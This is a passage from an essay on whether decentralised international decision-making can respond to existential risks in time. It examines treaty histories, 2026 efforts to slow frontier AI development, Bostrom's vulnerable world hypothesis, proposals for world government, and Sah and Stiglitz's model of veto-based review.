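The eradication of smallpox is strong evidence that universal compliance does not always require a central authority. But vaccination was cheap, and it protected a country's people even if neighbouring countries did nothing. A ban on dangerous research gives no such protection to the country that adopts it. The smallpox effort succeeded after 19 years, but the disease was still killing around two million people a year in 1967.

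### Nuclear and biological weapons

The Baruch Plan of June 1946 proposed international control of atomic energy, but the United States and the Soviet Union had still not agreed on it when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb about three years later, in August 1949. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs once inspections were working, whereas the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Either order required one side to rely on the other's good faith.

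Premise 3 was therefore true of the plan, but a faster procedure would hardly have helped, because the two governments whose consent mattered most disagreed about who should take the first risk. No voting rule could have forced either to disarm.

Agreement came quickly when few states were needed and a crisis had frightened their leaders. American, British and Soviet negotiators had been discussing a test ban since 1958. In July 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, they settled a ban on all but underground tests in under two weeks, and it entered into force that October. France and China did not join, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. To avoid such gaps, the comprehensive ban of 1996 was written so that 44 named states with nuclear technology had to ratify it before it could enter into force. Nine of them, including the United States, Russia and China,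 have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification. Even so, North Korea was the only state to announce a nuclear test explosion between 1999 and 2025, so a treaty can influence behaviour before it enters into force.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has also done better than might be expected of a treaty that states can decline to join or can leave. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Agreements between Washington and Moscow, along with the end of the Cold War, helped reduce the world's stock from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000. But New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no successor ready.

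States banned the use of biological weapons in 1925 and their possession in a 1972 convention, but the convention did not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret weapons programme. In 1979, an anthrax leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Members of the convention spent six years drafting a verification system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets. The talks collapsed because they required consensus. A working group set up in 2022 has reopened the subject, but the convention still has no way to verify compliance, 51 years after it took effect. A ban on mirror bacteria could easily lack verification too, since its inspectors would have to look inside the same sorts of laboratory.

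### Climate and pandemics

Members of the 1992 climate convention have never agreed on when to allow a vote, so they decide by consensus. At Copenhagen in 2009, a handful of governments, including those of Bolivia, Sudan and Venezuela, stopped the conference from adopting an accord that the largest emitters had negotiated. A year later in Cancún, only Bolivia objected, and the Mexican chair overruled it, saying that consensus did not mean unanimity. A chair can therefore overrule a small state that objects alone, but probably would not do the same to China or the United States.

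The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for rich countries and took more than seven years to enter into force. The United States never ratified it. The Paris Agreement, in which each government sets its own target, entered into force in eleven months, but nobody can penalise a government for missing its target. The United States left it for the second time in January 2026 and announced that it would leave the 1992 UN climate convention too. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990.

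Governments began negotiating the WHO Pandemic Agreement in 2022. Negotiators missed their first deadline in 2024, and the World Health Assembly adopted the text in May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. Governments cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that companies make from them. Countries likely to supply samples want a guaranteed share of the products, while countries with large drug industries want quick access to samples and looser obligations. The annex was due in May 2026 and is still unfinished. Once it is finished, the agreement will still need 60 ratifications to take effect.

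Amendments to the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting outbreaks, moved much faster. The same assembly adopted them in June 2024, and they took effect in September 2025 for every state that had not objected. The United States objected but could not stop them from taking effect elsewhere. The amendments were less ambitious than the agreement, which probably explains part of the difference in speed. But because silence counted as consent, they also did not have to wait for parliaments to act.

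### Why some agreements were quick

The ozone treaty was cheap to comply with. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared estimates of the two protocols' costs and benefits for the United States. Montreal was expected to bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion, and its benefits would have exceeded its costs even if the country had acted alone. Kyoto would have cost $325 billion for benefits of $12 billion. Climate economists dispute such figures, and later estimates of the damage from warming are often much higher, but Sunstein's comparison helps explain why the US government led the Montreal negotiations and abandoned Kyoto. Chemical companies could also make substitutes for CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them.

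Some of the remaining hold-outs joined because they were offered money. China and India joined the ozone treaty after its members created a fund in 1990 to pay developing countries' extra costs. The pandemic annex is also largely about compensation, but the parties cannot agree on how much, so offering compensation does not always save time.

Rivalry prevents cooperation less reliably than one might expect. The superpowers cooperated against smallpox at the height of the Cold War, and the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. It also turned the smallpox virus into a weapon. Its government was willing to help end a disease that gave nobody an advantage, but it secretly broke a treaty on weapons that might give it one.

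Governments can reach an agreement within months of a shock if it requires little of them. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, they adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September, and it took force in October. It required states to tell one another about accidents that might spread radiation across borders, but not to close any reactors.

Stone's *Risk in International Politics* (2009) gives a more general reason why governments respond weakly to new dangers. For most risks, a badly exposed minority raises the average exposure, so the typical voter or state has less to lose than the average. In Stone's model, the logarithm of exposure follows a bell curve. If its standard deviation is one, average exposure is 65% higher than the median state's, and the median state decides under majority rule. Under a three-quarters rule, the deciding state has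 less than a third of the average exposure. Spending on a newly discovered danger starts at zero, and the deciding state's reluctance to increase it keeps it low.

Stone also rejects scientific uncertainty as an excuse for governments to wait. Uncertainty makes insurance more attractive to anyone who dislikes risk, because doing nothing is also risky.

Human extinction would affect every country, so Stone's mechanism should be weaker for a danger that all governments recognise as existential. Governments would still differ in how likely they thought extinction was and in what they would lose by complying.

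### Gridlock and ways through it

Thomas Hale, David Held and Kevin Young argue in *Gridlock* (2013) that global cooperation has become harder because it once succeeded. The institutions founded after 1945 helped to prevent another world war and allowed economies to grow together. As a result more countries became powerful, and their affairs became more entangled. Hale, Held and Young trace four obstacles to this history:

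- More governments, with more varied interests, now have to agree.
- Old institutions preserve the balance of power at their founding, as with the five permanent vetoes on the UN Security Council.
- The problems reach deeper into domestic life. A tariff agreement could stop at the border, but climate policy affects every power station and farm.
- So many bodies now overlap that they duplicate work, and states can take a dispute to whichever one suits them.

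This account fits climate better than weapons. The Baruch Plan failed when the UN was a year old and two governments mattered most, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took 25 years during the supposed golden age. Veto player theory also suggests that adding new powers causes gridlock only if they want something outside the range of what the old ones wanted.

In *Beyond Gridlock* (2017), Hale, Held and others looked for exceptions and found progress where a major power's interests had changed, an international body was independent enough to adapt, or campaigners had allied with sympathetic governments. Cities, companies and other bodies could sometimes coordinate around a common goal while states were deadlocked, as many did on climate after the Copenhagen summit.

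For an existential risk, a change in a major power's interests is more useful than voluntary action by cities and companies, because it could close the one laboratory that refuses to stop, which voluntary action can't do. A similar shift in interests happened after the Cuban missile crisis.

### A record written by survivors

None of these delays ended in human extinction, but if one had, no one would have survived to record it. Any historical record therefore makes delay look safer than it was. Eight decades without nuclear war could reflect a low annual risk, or a fairly high one and good luck.

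Famous treaties are also a poor sample of dangers. Including threats that governments ignored altogether would make the average delay longer, and including threats that countries dealt with separately might make it shorter. No one knows what a central authority would have done in the same cases. A world government in 1974 might have banned CFCs at once, or manufacturers might have persuaded it to wait.

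The evidence supports a weaker version of premise 3, that the delay sometimes exceeds the time available. Showing that it often does would require forecasts of future dangers as well as dates of past treaties. If a rule against mirror bacteria came into force 15 years after the 2024 warning, as the ozone treaty did after its own warning, it would do so in 2039. RAND estimates that the technology will arrive between 2036 and 2056, so the rule would probably be in time but could be up to three years late.

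### The attempt to slow artificial intelligence

The effort to slow the development of AI is still at an early stage. In May 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. That is a reasonable date for when the danger was recognised, though many experts still doubt it. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI.

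In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

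Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlined a law. Developers of the most advanced models would have to assess those models' risks, submit to outside testing and give resident evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

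David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, while businesses making many small specialised models cannot. The strength of this objection depends on which models the law covers. Amodei's proposals concern frontier models, which few companies can afford to train, but some safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter.

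Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Responding to the September essay in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the industry cannot regulate itself, and that bank inspectors are effective only because the government can punish banks. The November proposals partly address this objection by calling for legislation. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China.

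#### Whose consent an American law needs

Several AI bills were competing in Congress by October. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that one bipartisan Senate bill seemed far from a deal. After the Democrats won the November elections, Hashim (2026) judged strong legislation much more likely in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, and gave early estimates of up to 56 Democratic seats in the Senate and 261 in the House.

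That would still leave other veto players. The Democrats would be at least four votes short of the 60 needed for most important bills in the Senate. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that a bill must also survive a veto from an administration that favours light regulation. Overriding the president would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even a united Democratic Party would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House. It might find some, as Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee on energy and commerce, has said he supports a kill switch for AI models that "go rogue", according to Hashim and Irwin. But a kill switch is a much smaller demand than a power to block training.

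#### Relations with China

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Like the Chernobyl convention, this agreement was quick to reach, required little of the parties and left everyone free to carry on as before. In November Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI, the American treasury secretary said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither leader has accepted a limit on AI development. At the same summit Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*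 (2026).

The United States also tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips in the week of the summit. Amodei wants to keep such export controls while seeking an agreement on safety. The controls may preserve a lead that makes it less dangerous for American companies to slow down. But Beijing may also conclude from them that talk of safety is a way to win the race, which would make an agreement harder to reach.

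#### What one company's restraint achieved

Anthropic has meanwhile postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He adds that they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

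The AI Futures Project modelled the six-week delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic continued its other research, and its decision did not bind other companies. Anthropic said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend), so it could be worthwhile even if it gave the world very little extra time. Other companies might also copy the delay. Amodei has long argued that visible good practice puts pressure on competitors, but that also takes time.

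Binding rules do only modestly better in the same group's model. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every incremental improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts.

If Lifland is right that safety needs many years, an American law cannot provide that time without China's agreement. Negotiating that agreement would take more than three years if it took as long as the Pandemic Agreement. That is at least three times the longest lead that Amodei describes, and verification would still have to follow.

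## The case for a central authority that can act in time

A central authority, meaning a body that can impose a decision on all relevant actors, would not have to wait for consent from China or anyone else. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the most careful argument for creating that power before anyone knows which danger will require it.

### Bostrom's hypothesis

Making an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom thinks this was lucky for humanity. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard it would be to build a bomb. If a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough, secrecy would have failed because other scientists would have made the same discovery, and no government could have confiscated every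 window and battery. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to cause mass destruction whatever the punishment, which would be over 8,000 people today.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. First, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. Second, states have no reliable way to solve coordination problems with each other when vital security interests are at stake. Third, motives vary widely. Many people and governments pursue money, power or comfort, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Only the second feature concerns the division of power between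 states, so a dictator who ruled the whole world but could not monitor what people did in private would remove that feature and leave the other two.

Making people less destructive would help little. Devastating civilisation might take a single attacker with a lethal pathogen or hundreds with one bomb each. Suppose the number needed is as likely to lie between one and ten as between ten and 100, or between 100 and 1,000, and so on. Halving the number of would-be attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 would then lower the risk by only about 8%. Bostrom uses similar reasoning to suggest a reduction of 5 or 10%.

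Bostrom has more faith in two other remedies, and the right one depends on the danger. The first is preventive policing, the ability to stop almost anyone from carrying out a highly illegal act. The second is global governance, the ability to solve the gravest problems between states even when some have strong reasons to refuse to cooperate.

| Vulnerability | Bostrom's example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
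| Type 1: individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing, plus global governance if any state refuses to police |
| Type 2a: powerful actors have incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | Global governance |
| Type 2b: many actors have incentives to do small harms that add up | Global warming of 15 or 20°C | Global governance, usually with ordinary policing |
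| Type 0: a technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter | Neither is reliable, though greater caution might help |

If one person could release a pathogen that would kill billions, the world would need both remedies. Every state would have to watch its citizens closely enough to stop a release in time, and Bostrom says it would be unacceptable for even one state to refuse, including to protect a constitutional right to privacy. To show how far this might go, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers respond. He estimates that it would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

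Surveillance of citizens would do little to prevent a nuclear first strike and might make one more likely. The bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. A central authority also offers no protection against hidden dangers, which Bostrom defines as cases where even well-coordinated actors would go ahead because they had misjudged the risk.

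Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He sets the threshold below extinction because many people would accept more surveillance, or even a world government, to prevent something as terrible as a nuclear holocaust. But premise 5 compares existential risks with one another. The world could recover from losing 15% of its people, but a permanent tyranny would by definition never end. So a central authority might increase existential risk even if the hypothesis is true in this form. Bostrom mentions a version about existential catastrophe but mostly uses the lower threshold.

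### Acting before the danger is visible

Bostrom doubts that independent states would manage to cooperate if they waited until a specific danger came into view. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war might destroy them, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament, and the world spent more than $10 trillion on nuclear arms. A greater danger might make states more willing to cooperate, but it might also give them stronger reasons to cheat.

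Coordination takes time even when it succeeds. Somebody has to explain why a measure is necessary and answer the objections. States must then negotiate a version they can all accept, settle the details and build the institutions to carry it out. Hold-outs and domestic opponents can delay this for decades, and by the time one reluctant state is ready, another may have changed its mind. But there could be very little time between everyone recognising the danger and the last moment to act on it. Everyone might even recognise the danger only after that moment, if people can go on denying it until then or if explaining it would teach others how to cause it.

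The ozone treaty took 15 years. If an agreement that slow were the only protection against a danger that became obvious five years before it struck, states would have to start work ten years before the danger was obvious. Bostrom also imagines a journal publishing a biological result that a blogger then turns into a recipe for mass destruction. The authorities might have only days or hours to respond, and a surveillance system able to do so would take many years to build, so he concludes that the capacity must exist beforehand.

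This argument for speed is better than a list of slow treaties, because it does not depend on how long agreements usually take. Success against every other danger will not help if a single one comes with too little warning. The argument supports having some capacity ready, but a general authority over states is only one way to have it. Inspectors with standing permission to enter laboratories would also save time. Bostrom suggests that it might be prudent to begin with partial measures, such as tracking dangerous materials and checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff, though he warns that they cover only some of the possible dangers.

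He also considers building a surveillance system and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that this could make oppression more likely, since later rulers might switch it on, though a careful system built in calm times might forestall a worse one built in a panic. One safeguard would be to require several independent bodies to consent before anyone could use it. But each body could then block its use, and with only hours of warning, their disagreements could cause the delay the system is meant to avoid.

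Bostrom calls his argument a *pro tanto* reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He says almost nothing about the disadvantages, which he regards as serious and already well known, and leaves open whether they outweigh the advantages. He adds that the reason's strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. The argument also does not depend on who governs. A superpower strong enough to impose a rescue plan on everyone else in an emergency would satisfy it as well as a world parliament would.

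### Whether the world is vulnerable

The economist Robin Hanson answered an early version of the paper in a post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). He had seen no data series showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs, planes or computers. He quoted Anders Sandberg, a catastrophic-risk researcher who had looked for such a trend without finding a strong one. The lethality of weapons rose very steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the heavier weapons need large support teams, and a nuclear weapon is about as lethal per dollar as an assault rifle.

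This is good evidence that mass destruction has not been getting steadily easier. It is weaker evidence about a sudden discovery, which is what the hypothesis concerns. It also dates from before AI systems could do much of the work of skilled specialists, so a small group may no longer need such a large team.

Hanson's other objection is that extreme cases are a poor basis for policy. For every unlikely disaster that a stronger government might prevent, someone can describe another that it might cause, and it is hard to weigh one against the other. This is fair, but it applies equally to anyone confident that the present arrangement is safe. Bostrom claims only that nobody should be at all confident that the hypothesis is false.

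Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, argues that an easy way to destroy everything could exist even though none has occurred by chance. He reasons that chance explores only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while a scientist who understands the subject can search for the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet covered in magnesium sand under an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, where fire would be almost unknown. Its inhabitants would have no reason to fear fire until they learned enough chemistry to set the whole surface alight.

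Nielsen adds that whether such a recipe exists depends on accidents of history as well as on the laws of physics. Mirror bacteria, for example, would be dangerous largely because of what immune systems happen to have evolved to recognise. Creating one would still take an advanced laboratory, so they do not yet make mass destruction easy in Bostrom's sense. Nielsen leaves the question open and would like to keep most of the benefits of liberal institutions while guarding against catastrophe.

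New technology can also supply defences, such as better vaccines and protective equipment, and faster progress might bring them sooner. But once invented, these defences still have to be distributed, and defenders have to keep protecting people everywhere against an attacker who may need to release a pathogen only once.

### Getting to a world government

The timing argument poses a problem for creating a central authority by treaty. States would have to give up the power to refuse before they could see the danger that justified doing so, when they have the least reason to agree. Bostrom notes that one actor could impose a scheme faster, but only if it already had overwhelming power over the others.

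Some scholars of international relations expect a world authority to emerge. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, review their theories and argue that such a system would make extinction less likely by reducing the risk of war between great powers and ending the arms races that lead them to neglect safety. The Soviet weapons programme, for example, leaked anthrax at Sverdlovsk and could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox. Global institutions might even be necessary for protection against asteroids. Jebari and Adler cite the astronomer Carl Sagan's argument that a deflection system could increase the risk of extinction if countries did not trust one another, because it could also steer an asteroid towards the Earth.

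Part of this conclusion follows from their definition of a world system of governance, which must significantly reduce the risk of war and greatly help states to cooperate. A system with those effects would lower the risk of extinction, but an actual world authority might not have them. The definition also includes arrangements much looser than a world state, such as Daniel Deudney's proposed federation, in which nobody could use the most destructive weapons unless several separate authorities agreed. Because they consider only extinction, they leave out the danger of a permanent tyranny.

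The theorist Alexander Wendt guesses that a world state will form within about 200 years. Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. If that risk stayed the same each century and the world state took the full 200 years to form, the chance of a catastrophe before then would be about 31%.

Torbjörn Tännsjö's *Global Democracy and the Resort to Despotism* (2019) proposes a short cut to a democratic world government, which he wants mainly to deal with global warming. He thinks the problem this government would solve also prevents states from creating it. Each country's citizens would rather free ride on other countries' emissions cuts, so they elect politicians who seek exemptions. Likewise, no country wants to give up its army until it sees the others doing so. In an earlier book he suggested a gradual route, with a parliamentary assembly at the United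 Nations and disarmament by countries with safe borders. He now calls this naive because it might take centuries.

As a last resort, he would reverse the order, with despotism first and democracy later. He wants an existing body to seize power and chooses the UN Security Council. He rejects the World Bank because it has money but no army and gives Western countries too many votes. After a shock such as the sudden collapse of glaciers in West Antarctica, the Council's representatives would agree among themselves to take charge, ideally with their governments' tacit support. Without that support, they would have to ignore any order to use a veto. They would enforce their decisions with economic sanctions and the armies of powerful members, and no country could secede.

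A takeover has an advantage over a treaty because it needs the states' consent only once, while members of a treaty can leave at any time. Governments that would not sign a treaty might still accept a takeover, because in a prisoner's dilemma each side would break a promise but might welcome an enforcer that bound the other side as well. The weakness is enforcement, since the new government would begin with no forces of its own and the armies it relied on would still answer to Washington, Beijing or Moscow.

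It is hard to see how the new government could deal only with global warming, as Tännsjö insists it must to avoid falling into disrepute. By his own account, it would have to resettle refugees and divide the costs fairly between countries. To stop emissions, it would also have to regulate power stations, farms and transport all over the world. Few subjects would be left outside its control, and fear of disrepute is a weak restraint on rulers whom people can't vote out or escape.

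He expects the rulers to share power eventually because despotism is unstable. People make sacrifices more willingly when everyone contributes under fair rules, so the government would offer elections to gain their support. He also relies on the political theorist Robert Goodin's view that accountability, once extended, almost never contracts, though it did in Germany in 1933 and in Chile in 1973. Rulers can also seek legitimacy without sharing power. Petr Špecián observes in *Democracy and Anthropic Risk* that even the most brutal dictatorships pay lip service to democratic values.

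Tännsjö's regime would have to impose heavy sacrifices on everyone for decades while still depending on their approval. The legal route he suggests, amending the UN Charter, is no easier. Two-thirds of the member states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must ratify an amendment, but the takeover would already have abolished sovereign states. If he is wrong about the rulers' motives, the regime could become a tyranny with no outside power left to end it.

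Such a gamble might make sense if warming were about to destroy humanity, as Tännsjö fears. But Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, judge that climate change has only a small chance of directly causing extinction or permanent collapse, although it makes other catastrophes more likely.

### If nobody knows which system is safest

Porter and Gibbons ask for much less than Tännsjö. They start from John Rawls's theory of justice and try to show that justice may not require democracy. Rawls imagined people in an "original position", choosing the principles of a just society without knowing who they would be in it or which generation they would belong to. They must therefore choose principles that they would want earlier generations to have followed, and nobody would want their ancestors to have followed principles that made human survival less likely.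 Rawls also allowed that meeting basic needs comes before his other principles, and people must be alive to use political rights.

People in Rawls's original position would know that voters are ignorant and short-sighted, and that some untried system might do better. Porter and Gibbons compare them to a gambler who has no time to inspect the horses but sees one hobble past with three legs in casts. The other horses may be in worse condition, but the gambler has reason to doubt that this one will win every race. Similarly, people in the original position have reason not to insist on democracy. Porter and Gibbons call this reason significant but not necessarily decisive. They would keep every other freedom that Rawls protects, so their argument does not justify ordinary dictatorship.

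The comparison leaves out democracy's record so far. Democracies are richer than existing dictatorships and less prone to famine. Porter and Gibbons reply that liberal institutions other than voting may explain this, and that a liberal system without equal votes might do even better, which is possible but has not been shown.

Some defenders of democracy appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem. If 10,001 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. That falls to about 2% if each person has a 49% chance. Porter and Gibbons doubt that most voters have a better than 50% chance of being right on questions as technical as existential risk, and they point out that such questions rarely appear on the ballot.

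Even if they are right, their argument does not support a central authority. They argue against equal political liberty, which includes an equal vote and equal access to public office. A country could give educated citizens extra votes and keep all its courts and vetoes, while a world government could give everyone one vote and let nobody block its decisions. Their proposal, political experimentalism, may even favour decentralised power. They want different societies to try different systems and compare the results, and a single world government would leave nothing to compare it with.

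Špecián agrees that the world needs political experiments but would keep them democratic. He thinks benevolent despotism is unrealistic and that people have tried only a few of the possible forms of democracy. One little-used form is quadratic voting, which gives each citizen a budget of credits. The number of votes they cast on a proposal is the square root of the credits they spend on it, so one credit buys one vote and 49 credits buy seven. Ten people who each spend 49 credits on a proposal would outvote 60 people who each spend one credit against it. This could help a minority alarmed about a neglected danger, though it could equally help an industry that stands to lose from regulation.

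To test such ideas, Špecián proposes a "digital playground", perhaps adapted from multiplayer online games, where groups could adopt different rules and people could move freely between them. Failure there would do little harm, so experiments would be easier to run but less informative about emergencies. People also can't move away from an existential risk as they could from a group in the playground. Špecián says that time is short and calls the proposal a preliminary sketch.

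### What governments can do without one

Shulman and Thornley show how much catastrophe prevention a national government could justify using standard methods. American agencies put a money value on small reductions in citizens' risk of death, based on what people will pay for them. Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, they put the risk of such a catastrophe at about 1.85% over a decade.

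Shulman and Thornley propose precautions that include better protective equipment, monitoring waste water for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. These would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. If they reduced the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, they would save an average of 181,500 American lives. At $7 million per life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, that is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. On these figures, the precautions would pay for themselves if they reduced the risk by 0.062 percentage points. Nobody can measure a change this small, so the case depends on Shulman and Thornley's judgement that the precautions would achieve it.

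The calculation counts only American lives, so the United States would have reason to pay even if every other country refused, and no other country can veto its spending. Shulman and Thornley blame its low spending partly on public ignorance of the risks and on politicians who gain little by acting. A world government might have the same failings. Countries could also share the cost of larger measures without a world government. On these figures, a measure that cost $1 trillion for the same reduction in risk would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries.

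Shulman and Thornley also argue that this approach would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that demanded extreme sacrifices for the sake of future generations. The most effective precautions already pass the cost-benefit test, and each one leaves less risk for the next to remove. If safer research halved the chance of a serious outbreak, and monitoring halved the chance that an outbreak ended in catastrophe, the first measure adopted would remove half the original risk and the second would remove only a quarter.

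But they compare spending policies, and a government cannot close a laboratory abroad by spending money at home. If one country allowed its scientists to create mirror bacteria, the others could offer to pay it to stop, as the ozone treaty's members paid China and India to join. If it still refused, they would have to coerce it or accept the risk.

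## When the power to block prevents disaster

The power to refuse can stop bad measures as well as good ones. Most of the refusals described so far blocked good ones, as when a government refuses to close a laboratory that really is dangerous. In veto player theory, a refusal shows only that the actors want different things. To work out when blocking prevents disaster, we need a theory in which people share a goal but sometimes misjudge how to reach it. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) develops such a theory for organisations that must accept or reject projects.

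### Good measures lost and bad measures passed

Sah and Stiglitz compare three ways of organising fallible reviewers. In a hierarchy, a proposal moves up one level at a time and goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, a proposal that one unit rejects can go to another, and it goes ahead as soon as any unit approves it. In a committee, everyone reviews the proposal at the same time, and the rules can require any number of approvals from one to all.

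Suppose each reviewer approves a good measure with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3, and that reviewers make mistakes independently. The chance that three reviewers all approve a bad measure is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%. The chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 66%.

| Rule | Good measures passed | Bad measures passed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 80% | 30% |
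| All three must approve | 51% | 3% |
| Any one of three can approve | 99% | 66% |
| Two of three must approve | 90% | 22% |

The basic case for gridlock is that three vetoes stop nine-tenths of the bad measures that a single reviewer would let through, though they also block almost half of the good ones.

Sah and Stiglitz call the hierarchy centralised and the polyarchy decentralised, but critics of the present world order count both as decentralised power. States that can each veto a treaty resemble the levels of a hierarchy, so they will block some good measures. Laboratories that can each build a dangerous organism resemble the units of a polyarchy, so some bad projects will go ahead.

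The majority rule beats the single reviewer on both counts, so dispersed judgement is valuable even without vetoes. Larger committees can do better still. If five of seven reviewers must approve, 85% of good measures and 2.9% of bad ones pass. This rule blocks nearly as many bad measures as three vetoes do and loses far fewer good ones, but it requires four more reviewers.

The best rule depends on how much harm a bad proposal does compared with the benefit of a good one. If half of all proposals are good, and the harm equals the benefit, majority rule works best. Three vetoes work better once the harm is more than about twice the benefit. At 19 times the benefit, even three vetoes let too many bad proposals through, and it would be better to reject everything or add more reviewers. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that a committee should require a larger consensus when the proposals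 it faces are worse.

Existential risks do not always call for vetoes, because a veto can block a measure that would have prevented extinction as well as a decision that would have caused it. Where wrongly approving a measure and wrongly rejecting one could both be fatal, the ratio of harms moves back towards one and the advantage of vetoes disappears.

In the model, if each review takes a year, a three-level hierarchy needs three years to approve anything, while a committee takes one year even if it requires unanimity. So some of the delay that people blame on vetoes comes from reviewing in sequence, as when a bill passes from one chamber of Congress to the other and then to the president. Reviewing in sequence does save effort, because the lowest level rejects most bad measures. A three-level hierarchy reviews the average bad measure only 1.4 times, while a committee of three always carries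 out three reviews.

### When reviewers share a mistake

These figures depend heavily on reviewers making their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that each reviewer has a 90% chance of approving the most persuasive quarter of bad measures, and a 10% chance of approving the rest. A single reviewer still approves 30% of bad measures. But three reviewers with vetoes would let through 18% rather than 3%, and a majority vote of three would let through 26%, hardly better than one person deciding alone. Ten reviewers with vetoes would still let through 9%, because almost all of them would approve the persuasive measures.

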